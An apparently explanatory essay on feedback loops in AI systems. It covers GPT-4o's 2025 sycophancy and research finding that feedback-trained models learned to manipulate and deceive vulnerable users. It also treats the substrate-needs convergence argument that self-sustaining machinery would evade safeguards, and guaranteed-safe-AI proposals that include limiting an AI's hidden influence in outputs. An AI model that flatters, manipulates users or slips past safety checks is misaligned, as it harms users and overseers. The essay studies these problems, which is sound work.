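In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, an AI system then used in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had also changed how the system used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

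OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version, in a comparison with the old one, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive.

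The trial with users was limited as a check because it relied partly on the same ratings that OpenAI had added to training. If people tend to approve of flattery, a system that learns to flatter will do well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI withdrew the update about five days after the rollout began, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

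Feedback control worked fairly well here after prediction had failed, because the problem was visible within days and OpenAI still had the old version. Neither condition would help much with a harm that takes years to appear, such as growing dependence on a chatbot for advice. OpenAI says that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that its safety work had not given this enough attention. Its understanding of how people used ChatGPT had become outdated as they adapted to the product.

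User ratings may also hide harm for longer than they did in this case. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI can make people less willing to repair conflicts while making them trust and prefer it more. Users would then give the AI higher ratings as the harm grew.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes an experiment in which AI systems trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the systems learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly. At that rate, a reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The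 experiment shows that good average ratings can conceal serious harm to a few people, but it does not show how often real users would be manipulated, because its users were simulated.

### Loops that run within a single task

A feedback loop can also run without retraining, because AI agents read the results of their earlier actions. In 2024 Alexander Pan and three colleagues described an agent that writes social media posts, sees how much engagement they attract, and makes later posts more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) attributes such side effects to optimising an objective too hard over repeated rounds of use.

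Later work found a feedback loop that does not depend on a badly chosen objective. When an agent's command to another program fails, the agent usually gets back a record containing the error message and the exact text of the command. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that this record made small language-model agents more likely to issue the same failed command again, in every system tested. The repeated text had a stronger effect than the information that the command had failed. Telling the agents not to repeat themselves did not solve the problem, but developers can change what the record contains, which is much easier than changing the AI system.

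The paper warns that this repair could have its own side effect, because an agent that keeps trying new commands after several failures may do more damage than one stuck repeating a harmless command.

### Accidents that no single part causes

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents come from the way a system's parts interact, and that two properties make such accidents likely. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot understand in time. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event follows another quickly, with little slack or opportunity to stop the sequence.

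The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 involved both. After the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They also misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling.

A university has many complex interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture can be held the following week. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are relatively easy to follow. Perrow thought that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling would eventually have serious accidents, and that extra safety devices might add new interactions. Other researchers replied that air traffic control and aircraft carriers have both properties but have operated for long periods with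 very few accidents. The theory therefore describes a danger better than it predicts how often accidents happen.

Two Amazon booksellers used pricing programs that drove the price of a book above $23 million. One program set its price at about 0.998 times its competitor's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Either rule would have been harmless if the competing price had stayed fixed, but together they raised the price by about 27% per round. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million after 52 rounds.

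AI agents may increase both of Perrow's properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. They can act on each other's outputs within seconds, and they exchange ordinary language, which can influence them in ways nobody designed. Hazard analysis does not yet adequately address this, and Barrett and colleagues leave systems with several AI agents to future work.

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 AI agents, each with an opinion on a contested topic from an online debate forum. In every round, another AI system sent the agents a summary of all their opinions, which they treated as coming from an expert when they updated their views. On one topic, a US judge's legacy, opinions started in two clusters and became extremely concentrated after 200 rounds. The agents had mistaken a summary of their own opinions for independent evidence.

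This convergence is partly a result of the setup, because the experimenters chose how much the agents would trust the summary. In records of real conversations with ChatGPT, Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower. In other cases it increased, so the records do not show a general decline in variety.

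### Which loops damp themselves

Most feedback loops do not grow out of control, and Farina and Perdomo argue that common ways of training AI systems already prevent this. Their theorem covers "no-regret" learning methods, whose average loss over time becomes almost as low as that of the best fixed setting chosen in hindsight. If developers choose at random among all the settings such a method has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however people respond. For ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the settings in small steps, the remaining error after *T* steps is at most proportional to 1/√*T* when the loss is convex.

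Systems from different companies can share the same environment, as competing navigation apps do. An earlier theorem guaranteed stability for *n* equally influential systems only if each system's *εβ*/*γ* was below 1/√*n*, which is 0.5 for four systems and 0.1 for a hundred. Farina and Perdomo's result does not require this condition.

It is a strong result, but a forecast can be "stable" in this sense while the traffic keeps changing. Suppose the app forecasts jams on Mill Street from the average of all past mornings instead of the latest one. Its forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, approaching 1/2. Yet the street still jams every second morning, because everyone takes it when the forecast is 1/2 and nobody does when it is slightly higher.

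The theorem also assumes that losses are bounded, and the guarantees for gradient descent hold only in limited settings. Suppose the prediction in the news example is capped at 100, with *ε* = 1.2. It reaches 100 after seven retrainings if the developers use only the latest count, and after about 160 if they use the average of all past counts. In both cases it then stays at 100, which counts as stable because no permitted prediction would be more accurate. Averaging still helps, because it gives people much more time to notice the growth and stop it.

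A feedback loop in everyday speech seems to have partly corrected itself. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) traces this to training on human feedback. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) compared how often these words appeared in unscripted podcasts with an estimate of how often they would have appeared without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts from 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected. Its use later fell to about 15% below the expected level.

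The decline began around the time a newer version became free and people started to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than expected. This is consistent with people correcting an influence once they notice it, but the timing does not prove that. The size of the original effect is also uncertain. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in AI-favoured words in speech but no significant rise in "delve", and cautions that AI might not be the cause.

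Loops damp themselves when each trip round makes a deviation smaller. Qiu and colleagues give an exact condition for a group of people who consult one AI system that also learns from them. If *λ*₁ is the weight the system gives to each person's belief, *λ*₂ is the weight each person gives to the system's belief, and there are *n* people, the group reaches the truth when

*nλ*₁*λ*₂ ≤ 1.

The group becomes confident in a false answer when its size times the square of the trust weight is above 1, because people keep counting their own beliefs as new evidence. With 100 people, a weight of 0.08 gives 100 × 0.08² = 0.64, while a weight of 0.12 gives 1.44. A larger population does not automatically cross the threshold, because people may trust each member of a large group less. Checking facts independently can also pull beliefs back towards the truth.

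A loop can cross the threshold because more people use the system, even if the system itself doesn't change. Suppose the news site's sensitivity, *ε*, is 1.5 times the share of readers who see its recommendations. At a 20% share, *ε* is 0.3 and the prediction settles at about 14. At 60%, *ε* is 0.9 and the prediction settles at 100. Above about 67%, it doesn't settle at all. The loop takes much longer to settle near the threshold, which gives some warning. Reducing a deviation to less than a tenth of its original size takes two retrainings at a 20% share and 22 at 60%. Developers could see this slowdown if they released the system in stages and waited long enough at each one.

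## The argument that uncontrolled effects would end human life

The feedback loops in retraining, recommendation and speech all run through people, who can notice a problem and respond. Forrest Landry, a philosopher and researcher, worries about a loop that would no longer need people. Machines would build the factories that make more machines, and environmental changes that helped machines persist would accumulate. Landry concludes that this would eventually kill everyone, even if people had chosen the machines' initial goals well. Remmelt Ellen, who credits Landry with the technical reasoning, calls the theory substrate-needs convergence, where a substrate is the physical material that something consists of.

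### Machinery that sustains itself

The theory concerns machinery that keeps learning and can operate, repair and replace all its own parts without human help, not the AI systems of 2026. Ellen called this machinery AGI in 2023 and fully autonomous AI in *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* (2025). An AI system that could do most people's jobs would not qualify if it still relied on people to dig up quartz or mend a power line.

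Nobody has built anything like the machinery Ellen describes, which would build and maintain itself. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, notes that every known system that does this is carbon-based. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves algorithms used in its own training, but contrasts this with a process that would keep improving itself given only computing resources, power and data. Ellen's machinery would also have to supply the computers and power. He does not expect it in the next few years. He also mentions Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies might never build it, partly because the whole supply chain would cost too much and partly because a company can't lay off machines in a downturn.

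### Selection without a plan

Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe concern what a machine would plan. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and keep itself running, because both help it reach the goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen describes a second process that doesn't involve planning. Self-sustaining machinery would consist of a huge number of parts that wear out and need replacing. Its programs and hardware would vary, and the variants whose effects happened to keep them running or get them copied would become more common.

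Suppose automated chip factories run two versions of a maintenance program, and one version happens to draw more river water for cooling. Machines running that version break down less often, so more of them last long enough to pass the program on. After many rounds of copying, most factories draw more water and the river runs low, although no part of the machinery had the goal of draining it.

Ellen argues that some selection is unavoidable, since it would occur if even one of quadrillions of variants ever had the slightest advantage. That seems right, but it does not show how strong the selection would be or that it would favour effects that harm people.

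Evolution is faster when generations are shorter, so the common objection that it is slow may not hold for machines and programs. Ellen quotes a 2007 calculation by Yudkowsky, in which a gene with a 3% advantage takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. That is about 19,000 years at 25 years per generation, 3,840 years for machines that last five years, and less than 15 years for programs that machines copy once a week. Ellen adds that learning would supply much better variants than random mutation does. He also rejects the assumption that the advantage stays at 3%, because it depends on circumstances. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene helps people where malaria is common but not where it is absent.

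People might build something like an immune system into the machinery to find and remove harmful variants. Ellen thinks selection would work against it. The body's immune system helps the body survive, so evolution preserved it. A safety system that protects people but uses the machinery's resources would not help the machinery survive, so parts that evaded or weakened it would be more likely to persist. The system would also remove only the variants it could detect and leave the others to spread. The selection problem is a real weakness in any safeguard that its host would be better off without.

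### Petillo's nine steps

In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), Will Petillo sets out the theory as eight premises and a conclusion. The "AI" in his list is a superintelligence powerful enough to shape world events and maintain itself. Slightly shortened, the steps are:

1. No system can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its wider environment completely.
2. Machinery that modifies itself, through repair, upgrades or replication, has effects that even the AI cannot foresee.
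3. Because of these effects, some newly learned or assembled parts will eventually act in more growth-oriented ways than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours growth-oriented parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. To protect the parts that serve its goals, the AI would need more control than any system of any type can have.
6. Over time, the parts and goals that best serve the parts' own needs replace the others.
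7. The physical needs of digital machines and biological life are fundamentally incompatible.
8. Self-sustaining artificial systems will have a competitive advantage over biological life.
9. Therefore the AI will eventually give in to the pressure to expand and destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

Petillo aims to show that the argument is plausible and says that proving it would take far more. He does not say whether he believes it. He compares the parts in the third premise to cancer cells, most of which the immune system suppresses while a few resist and kill the body. He treats whether a superintelligence would do better or worse than an immune system as a question of likelihood outside the essay's scope, but anyone deciding how much to worry needs an answer to it.

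### What chips and bodies need

Ellen's main example of incompatible needs is temperature. Silicon for chips melts only above 1,400 °C, which would burn a human body, while finished chips compute most efficiently when they are cold enough to freeze one. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, Roman Yen's summary of a dialogue by Landry, gives wider ranges, with carbon compounds generally reacting between −100 and 500 °C and silica compounds between 500 and 3,000 °C.

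People could not live inside a chip furnace, but they already work in the same buildings as such furnaces, so the example does not show that people cannot share a planet with them. Ellen accepts that machines could measure temperature and control it locally, and says the example is misleading in that respect. He is more concerned about countless subtler conditions that machines would need and no controller would track. He names few of them, so it is hard to judge how badly they would conflict with human needs. Yen's summary gives a clearer example of conflict, since people need oxygen and water, which can rust machines.

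Landry concludes that a barrier would have to separate the two kinds of life, and that only the machines would be strong enough to maintain it. The barrier could never fail, because machines that slipped through even one brief gap would multiply until they consumed everything alive. This assumes that nobody on either side could close the gap or destroy the machines that got through. Landry also argues that the machines would have no reason to maintain the barrier, since people could offer them no useful labour, ideas or means of reproduction in exchange.

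A sympathetic reader objected that this only restates the usual alignment problem, since machines that cared about people would protect them without payment. Landry replied that two agents can stay aligned only to the degree that they share a metabolism, meaning the way they take in and use energy. He derives this rule from the concepts of agency and alignment and does not test it on any case.

### The estimate of under 500 years

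Landry estimates that selection among the machinery's parts would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the whole ecosystem. Ellen gives four grounds for such speed:

- The machinery would start with abilities taken over from people, instead of evolving them from nothing.
- Standard hardware can copy and send programs very quickly.
- Factories can make new hardware in days to months, while people take decades to grow up.
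- The Earth is so far from ideal for machines that they would change it in much larger steps than people have.

These are good reasons to expect faster change than in biological evolution, which took more than three billion years to produce a species that could cause a mass extinction. But they do not support an estimate of 500 years or any other specific figure.

*Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* also says that the energy used by technology has followed an exponential curve for about a thousand years and that, if this continues, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. Lead melts at 327 °C. Ignoring the greenhouse effect, heating the surface to that temperature would take roughly 180,000 times the power people use today, so energy use would have to grow by about 3% a year for four centuries. This extrapolation doesn't involve selection among machine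 parts, and it would apply equally to a civilisation without AI. As the surface warmed, people would die before ordinary chips failed, and the chips would fail well before lead melted.

Ellen writes that calculating the actual rates is beyond his expertise. Landry and Anders Sandberg, who researches the long-term future, planned to work through some of the reasoning at a workshop, but other discussions distracted them.

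### The premise that control must fail

The argument depends on the fifth premise. If machinery could keep its harmful variants rare, selection could continue indefinitely without replacing the original goals. Ellen calls this premise the main crux, and Petillo agrees that the conclusion fails if the premise is false.

Ellen defends the argument by comparing two kinds of feedback, control and selection. A controller can correct only the effects that it detects, models, simulates and evaluates. Selection acts on every effect that helps a part persist, whether or not anything detects it, so Ellen concludes that selection will always act on more effects than control can correct. Petillo adds that errors may compound. The random motions of gas molecules average out, which makes the pressure of a gas predictable, but the motion of three bodies orbiting each other is chaotic. He suggests asking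 which of these systems the world resembles more.

However, a controller only has to keep the conditions people need within range, so the number of effects does not determine whether it succeeds. Suppose the copies of a harmful variant increase by 3% a month when nobody interferes, and inspectors, human or artificial, find and remove some of them each month. Removing 3% of the copies each month is just enough to make their number fall. If the inspectors cannot detect the variant at all, a single copy becomes a billion in about 58 years.

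Control therefore stops some variants but not others. Ellen has good reason to expect undetected variants, since the ones that remain are those inspection missed. But if a variant has spread through world industry and is making the air unbreathable, inspectors can detect the effect by measuring the air, even if nobody understands the variant's code. The fifth premise requires that the harm always appear too late or be too strong to correct, however the machinery and its inspectors are designed, and that would be very hard to prove.

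### Requests for a proof

Petillo writes that *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* does not prove the fifth premise because doing so is beyond its scope. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen did not provide one and instead asked whether readers would recognise a proof in unfamiliar analytical language. He saw no point in explaining how to formalise the reasoning until people understood its overall shape, which he said usually required them to spend at least a fifth as much time on it as he spent explaining it.

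Another reader asked for a short, fully specified argument about a simple case. Ellen replied that a simple model would not be fully specified, and that people would give up on a fully specified one because it would take too many steps. He compared this to the difficulty of proving Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which required a new formal language. The reader later agreed that the request had not been very sensible, but still thought even an incomplete toy model would be a big step forward.

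Ellen's dilemma is not convincing. The simplest case of the data-rate theorem, for example, is fully specified and takes one line to state. A similar model of selection among machine parts would be useful, even without covering the whole world, if it showed control failing for a reason that plausibly carries over to larger systems. Gödel's proof was also hard to read, but he published it in 1931 and other logicians could check it.

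Sandberg might have provided an independent check on the argument. Ellen mentions three long calls and names Sandberg as one of two careful thinkers who were patient enough to try to understand it. Ellen does not say that Sandberg accepts it.

### Whether spare capacity can cancel the errors

A commenter on Petillo's essay raised the common objection that engineers can achieve low failure rates, and added that an AI could run its systems below their limits and add backups, so that small errors cancel out instead of building up.

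Suppose three safeguards each fail in one year out of a thousand, and people die only if all three fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three failing together is one in a billion per year, or about one in two million over 500 years. If there is also a one-in-10,000 chance each year that a single event disables all three, the risk over 500 years rises to about 5%, almost all of it from that shared cause.

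Ellen's reply mainly gives a reason to expect safeguards to fail from shared causes. He says backups work well in aircraft because the software is not constantly changing. A computer can correct a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy, but an error is much harder to define in a program that keeps learning, and harder still in an economy of machines that rebuild each other. One learned change might weaken every safeguard at once.

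Another defender of the theory cited a Boeing 737 MAX that lost a panel in flight in January 2024. The panel covered an unused door opening, and workers had not refitted its bolts. Two fatal crashes had already led to closer oversight. The defender argued that control fails wherever nobody thought to look, often through several small lapses that combine. The case supports that point but doesn't show that failures must accumulate, since everyone on board survived and airlines then inspected similar aircraft and found loose bolts on some of them. The comparison with extinction is still worrying because nobody would survive to find and fix the fault.

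A critic of *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggested that many copies of an AI could check each other's entire software and deactivate any corrupted copy. This could preserve fixed software for an extremely long time. Ellen replied that such methods work for simple errors but can't be extended to vaguer ones, such as harmful interactions across automated factories. A reader of *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* proposed keeping only a central controller fixed while the systems around it adapted. A completely frozen AI is not fully autonomous by Ellen's definition, because it no longer learns, but this design would still learn outside its core. The remaining question is whether the core could keep everything else safe, which is the subject of the fifth premise.

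### Whether an aligned AI would stop in time

Another commenter imagined a villager who protects his neighbours until a werewolf bites him. He learns that at the next full moon he will turn into a monster and kill them all, so he kills himself first. The commenter argued that an aligned AI would likewise shut itself down if it discovered the theory was true. Landry objected that the argument was circular, because protecting people already requires the kind of control that he thinks is impossible. He added that an AI that found lasting alignment impossible might pursue some other goal.

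The charge of circularity is only partly fair. Petillo assumes for the sake of argument that the AI starts out aligned, and stopping once takes much less control than staying safe forever. Petillo and Ellen make a stronger point about timing. An AI still inside a laboratory might only have to convince its operators not to build such systems, but one already running factories across the world might notice the drift too late. An attempt to shut down would then favour the parts that were hardest to switch off.

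One of Ellen's readers suggested that an AI could avoid this by destroying itself on a fixed date, after which people would create a fresh version. This would limit the time available for selection, but it depends on the shutdown working.

The critic who proposed copies that check each other also suggested that an aligned AI could put most of its machinery on other planets. Ellen compared a similar suggestion to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island, because some machines would stay, and those would multiply on Earth. This is a good reply if nothing makes the machines leave, but an AI with enough control over its parts could remove the ones that stayed.

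### Whether human restraint is a fair comparison

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, thought a civilisation of machines might keep a rule against exploiting the Earth. The commenter's example of such restraint was India, where the Hindu majority has never accepted using cows for meat.

Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short on the timescale of human evolution. People and cows also need almost the same conditions, and some people in India slaughter or export cattle. He thinks machines would need almost perfect restraint, because any group that broke the rule could keep growing at people's expense.

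His point about shared needs is the best of these. His point about time is hard to reconcile with an estimate of under 500 years, unless machines change much faster than people, as he believes they would. Restraint also doesn't have to be perfect if the machines that follow the rule can stop those that break it. Laws against murder work this way, though failing to stop even one violation would matter far more here.

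Petillo considers the objection that the theory would equally prove that humans must destroy themselves, because people also cannot foresee all the consequences of their actions and competition rewards them for growth too. He answers that people depend on the living world to survive. When they damage it they suffer, which pushes them back towards protecting it, whereas machines made of different materials would have no such built-in reason to protect it.

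This is an important concession, because if a strong enough reason can make people's very incomplete control good enough, then incomplete control is not fatal in itself. The argument then depends on whether machines could have an equally lasting reason to protect life. Petillo thinks selection could override a goal that engineers had built in, while people cannot stop needing food. That difference is plausible, but it does not prove that machines would fail unless the fifth premise is true and nothing could preserve the built-in goal.

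Ellen is less confident that humans are safe. One reader guessed that, without more powerful technology, a few thousand generations of selection would leave human societies valuing reproduction above everything else. Ellen said this matched his own intuition, at least if cultures fail to cooperate over their shared biological needs. But the reader expected a superintelligence to resist such drift because it would predict outcomes much better than people do.

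### How well each step is supported

| Step | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control is incomplete | Shown | Sensors, memory and computing power are all finite. |
| 2. Some effects are unforeseeable | Shown | Some of the environment is chaotic, and no measurement is perfect. |
| 3. Some parts grow more than intended | Plausible | Cancers do this in bodies, but nobody can yet observe self-sustaining machinery. |
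| 4. Selection favours those parts | Plausible | This follows if they pass on their traits and nothing removes them faster than they spread. |
| 5. The control needed exceeds the control possible | Asserted | Ellen and Petillo give reasons but no derivation. |
| 6. Growth-oriented parts replace the rest | Asserted | This follows from the fourth step only if the fifth holds. |
| 7. Machines and life have incompatible needs | Shown locally, asserted globally | Chip-making can kill people nearby, but walls and distance can separate the two. |
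| 8. Machines have the advantage | Plausible | Machines are faster and tougher in many ways, but living things repair and feed themselves. |
| 9. All biological life dies | Asserted | This needs the fifth step and a reason why growth would never stop short. |

The last step needs more defence than Petillo gives it. He considers whether machines might spare some of the living world once consuming it brought little benefit, but he dismisses this as grasping at straws and says sceptics must explain why any part would stay off limits indefinitely.

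Cappelen and colleagues make a related argument that powerful AI systems would come into conflict with people and seek power. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies that they need to describe a concrete mechanism by which this would destroy humanity, since nation states also have conflicting goals and that alone does not show that states will destroy humanity. An agent can also want some power without wanting unlimited power. Landry, Ellen and Petillo do describe a mechanism, which makes their argument stronger than that of Cappelen and colleagues, but they have not shown that it would keep operating until everyone was dead.

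### No guarantee is different from certain extinction

In 2023 Ellen distinguished two claims about self-sustaining machinery. The weaker claim is that nobody could ever soundly guarantee that its long-term risk of killing everyone would stay below an acceptable limit. The stronger claim is that, as long as the machinery persists, the probability of human extinction approaches certainty.

Even if uncontrolled effects could end human life, and some risk remains every year, it does not follow that extinction is certain. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% in the first year and halves each year after that. The yearly risks add up to 2%, so people have at least a 98% chance of surviving forever. *Survival Strategies* (2008) shows that, in general, a chance of surviving forever requires the chance of surviving each further period to rise fast enough.

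According to that paper, multiple independent copies can meet this condition if the survival of any one copy counts as success. This suits an AI preserving its software better than it suits humans, who all share one planet. The paper also warns that a system must predict its own behaviour to avoid destroying itself, a difficulty it connects to the halting problem. This supports Ellen's concern about machinery that keeps changing itself, but it doesn't support his certainty about the result.

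Even if extinction is certain, it might be very distant. Suppose the yearly risk falls more slowly, from 1% to half of 1%, a third of 1%, a quarter of 1%, and so on. These risks add up without limit, so extinction is certain eventually. Yet the chance is below 7% in the first 500 years and below 15% in the first million. A proof that extinction is certain would therefore also need to establish a rate to be very informative about the coming centuries.

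Nobody today can put a sound upper limit on the long-term risk from self-sustaining machinery, because nobody knows how it would work. This claim is weaker but better supported than the claim that nobody ever could, since future engineers might find a design that makes the risk easier to bound. Ellen thinks the weaker claim is enough reason not to build such machinery. The commenter who raised the example of India's cattle found the ecological picture behind the theory valuable, but told Ellen that calling extinction logically inevitable weakened the case.

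## Acting safely with an incomplete world model

Engineers who design a bridge do not know which lorries will cross it in thirty years. They assume a heaviest load, show that the bridge can bear it, and post a weight limit. The bridge is then safe for any mix of traffic within the limit, including mixes nobody imagined. Some proposals for AI apply the same idea, using limits meant to hold whatever happens in the unmodelled part of the world. Others are designed to detect and repair harm, on the assumption that some will get through. A few people think the only safe course is not to build the most autonomous systems.

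### Proofs about a world model

In 2024 David Dalrymple and his co-authors proposed a family of designs they called guaranteed safe AI. In these designs, each of an AI system's outputs must pass a check before it can affect the environment. The check relies on three components. The world model describes mathematically how outputs affect the environment, including what the designers don't know about it. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the output meets the specification if the world model is right.

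Suppose the city wants at most 300 extra cars on Mill Street in any 15 minutes. Nobody knows how many drivers will follow the app's advice, but the world model assumes that the share never exceeds 80%. The verifier can then approve a detour for up to 375 phones, because 80% of 375 is 300, but it would reject one for 2,000. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such a world model a sound overapproximation, meaning that everything it implies is true, although it leaves much unspecified. As in robust control, the guarantee covers every case up to a stated limit. This caution can leave road capacity unused. If only 20% of drivers follow the advice, 75 extra cars will use a street that could have taken 300.

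Andrew Dickson objects that a proof covers only the world model, not the world itself. Engineers used formal verification on the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. This let them rule out certain design errors, but it proved nothing about the landing itself. Similarly, even a perfect proof about a DNA synthesis machine would not show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Dickson also doubts that anyone can build adequate world models for the most serious threats. He thinks that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating a human body over a period of years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

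Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, replies that a useful guarantee needs much less than a full simulation. One could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and finding no pair that lets the virus in. Ammann accepts that this check would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The check would still require reliable predictions of how proteins interact, and a toxin can harm someone without infecting any cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the biology such proposals need is something like a thousand years of progress away.

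Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests proving something easier. A biosafety board would list the DNA sequences it considers safe, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. That seems feasible because it leaves the hard biological question to the board.

The designers also plan to monitor the system as it runs. If incoming data don't match the world model, a simpler backup controller takes over. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitoring but says it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This isn't quite fair, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and the monitor tests whether it is. A traffic counter on Mill Street could show that 90% of drivers were following the advice. Monitoring still has to measure the right thing early enough, though.

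A good backup can make the proof easier too. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring everything back to safety over the next couple of steps, rather than that the AI system will always behave well. Similarly, a train can safely travel at any speed that lets its brakes stop it before the next red signal. The design is much less useful for actions that a backup cannot stop or reverse, such as publishing a document.

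A clever AI system might also hide something harmful in an output that passes every check. Ammann proposes proving that the output is the *only* acceptable solution, so that the system can only give it or decline, which limits its influence to one bit. Most real tasks have many solutions. If 1,024 railway timetables met the specification equally well, the choice between them could carry ten bits. For such tasks, Ammann suggests setting an upper limit on the number of bits instead.

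These methods suit some environments much better than others. Ammann recommends them for power grids and supply chains, where the science is good and chaos does not dominate, but not for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. One commenter asked how anyone would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and there is no good answer yet. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates discuss well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but general AI when arguing that it is important. The objection has some merit, although Ammann says plainly that the approach is not a cure for all AI risk.

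### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into testing these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. The original plan was to run systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade people that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

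The programme has since changed. ARIA explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems had improved faster than it expected, so it would stop investing in specialised ones. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, who now directs the programme, moves the £18 million set aside for specialised systems to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and wants to strengthen society's resilience instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and will concentrate first on cybersecurity. Existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue.

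Dickson's objection is weakest against the new focus, because a program is much closer to its mathematical description than a power grid is. The new focus also has a good precedent in an earlier American military programme, where software with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by security testers, even aboard a helicopter with people in it. This result shows that proofs can protect the software inside a machine, but not that they can rule out a helicopter crash.

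AI systems can increasingly write proofs, which removes much of the labour that used to limit formal verification. Ammann points out that trust then depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to examine those most carefully. For example, an AI system could use an assumed figure of 80% to prove in seconds that 375 phones means at most 300 cars, but someone would still have to check whether the 80% was right.

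### Consulting every theory that still fits

A controller who doubts the 80% figure could keep several world models instead of one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls these models theories. Each theory's weight is its probability given the data so far, and this weight rises when the theory predicts new data better than the other theories do.

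They compare the theories to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could go against that person, but the highest chance of harm that any member predicts must be at least as high as the correct prediction.

Some theories are more plausible than others, so the method uses only those that still fit the evidence reasonably well. It ranks all the theories by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. An action may go ahead only if the chance of harm is acceptable under every theory kept.

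Suppose the app proposes a detour along Mill Street, and the city accepts a jam risk of up to 10%. Four theories about the traffic began with equal weights of 0.25, and the data have changed them as follows.

| Theory | Weight now | Chance of a jam |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 2% |
| C | 0.09 | 40% |
| D | 0.01 | 90% |

The weighted average risk is 5.7%, so a controller using the average would approve the detour. With *α* = 0.02, the method keeps A, B and C, drops D, and rejects the detour because the risk under C is 40%. Theory C might be that a rival app copies the detour.

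If one of the four theories is true, the probability that the method always keeps it is at least 1 − *α*/0.25, or 92%. With *α* = 0.2, the method would keep only A and B and approve the detour, but this lower bound would fall to 20%. Greater confidence therefore requires keeping less plausible theories and rejecting more actions.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a reward is too high. With a very small *α*, the method rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large *α*, it rarely intervened and the machine exploded often. With intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, so the experiment shows the trade-off more clearly than any advantage of the method. The threshold also matters, because if each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk of an explosion, the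 chance of at least one is about 93%.

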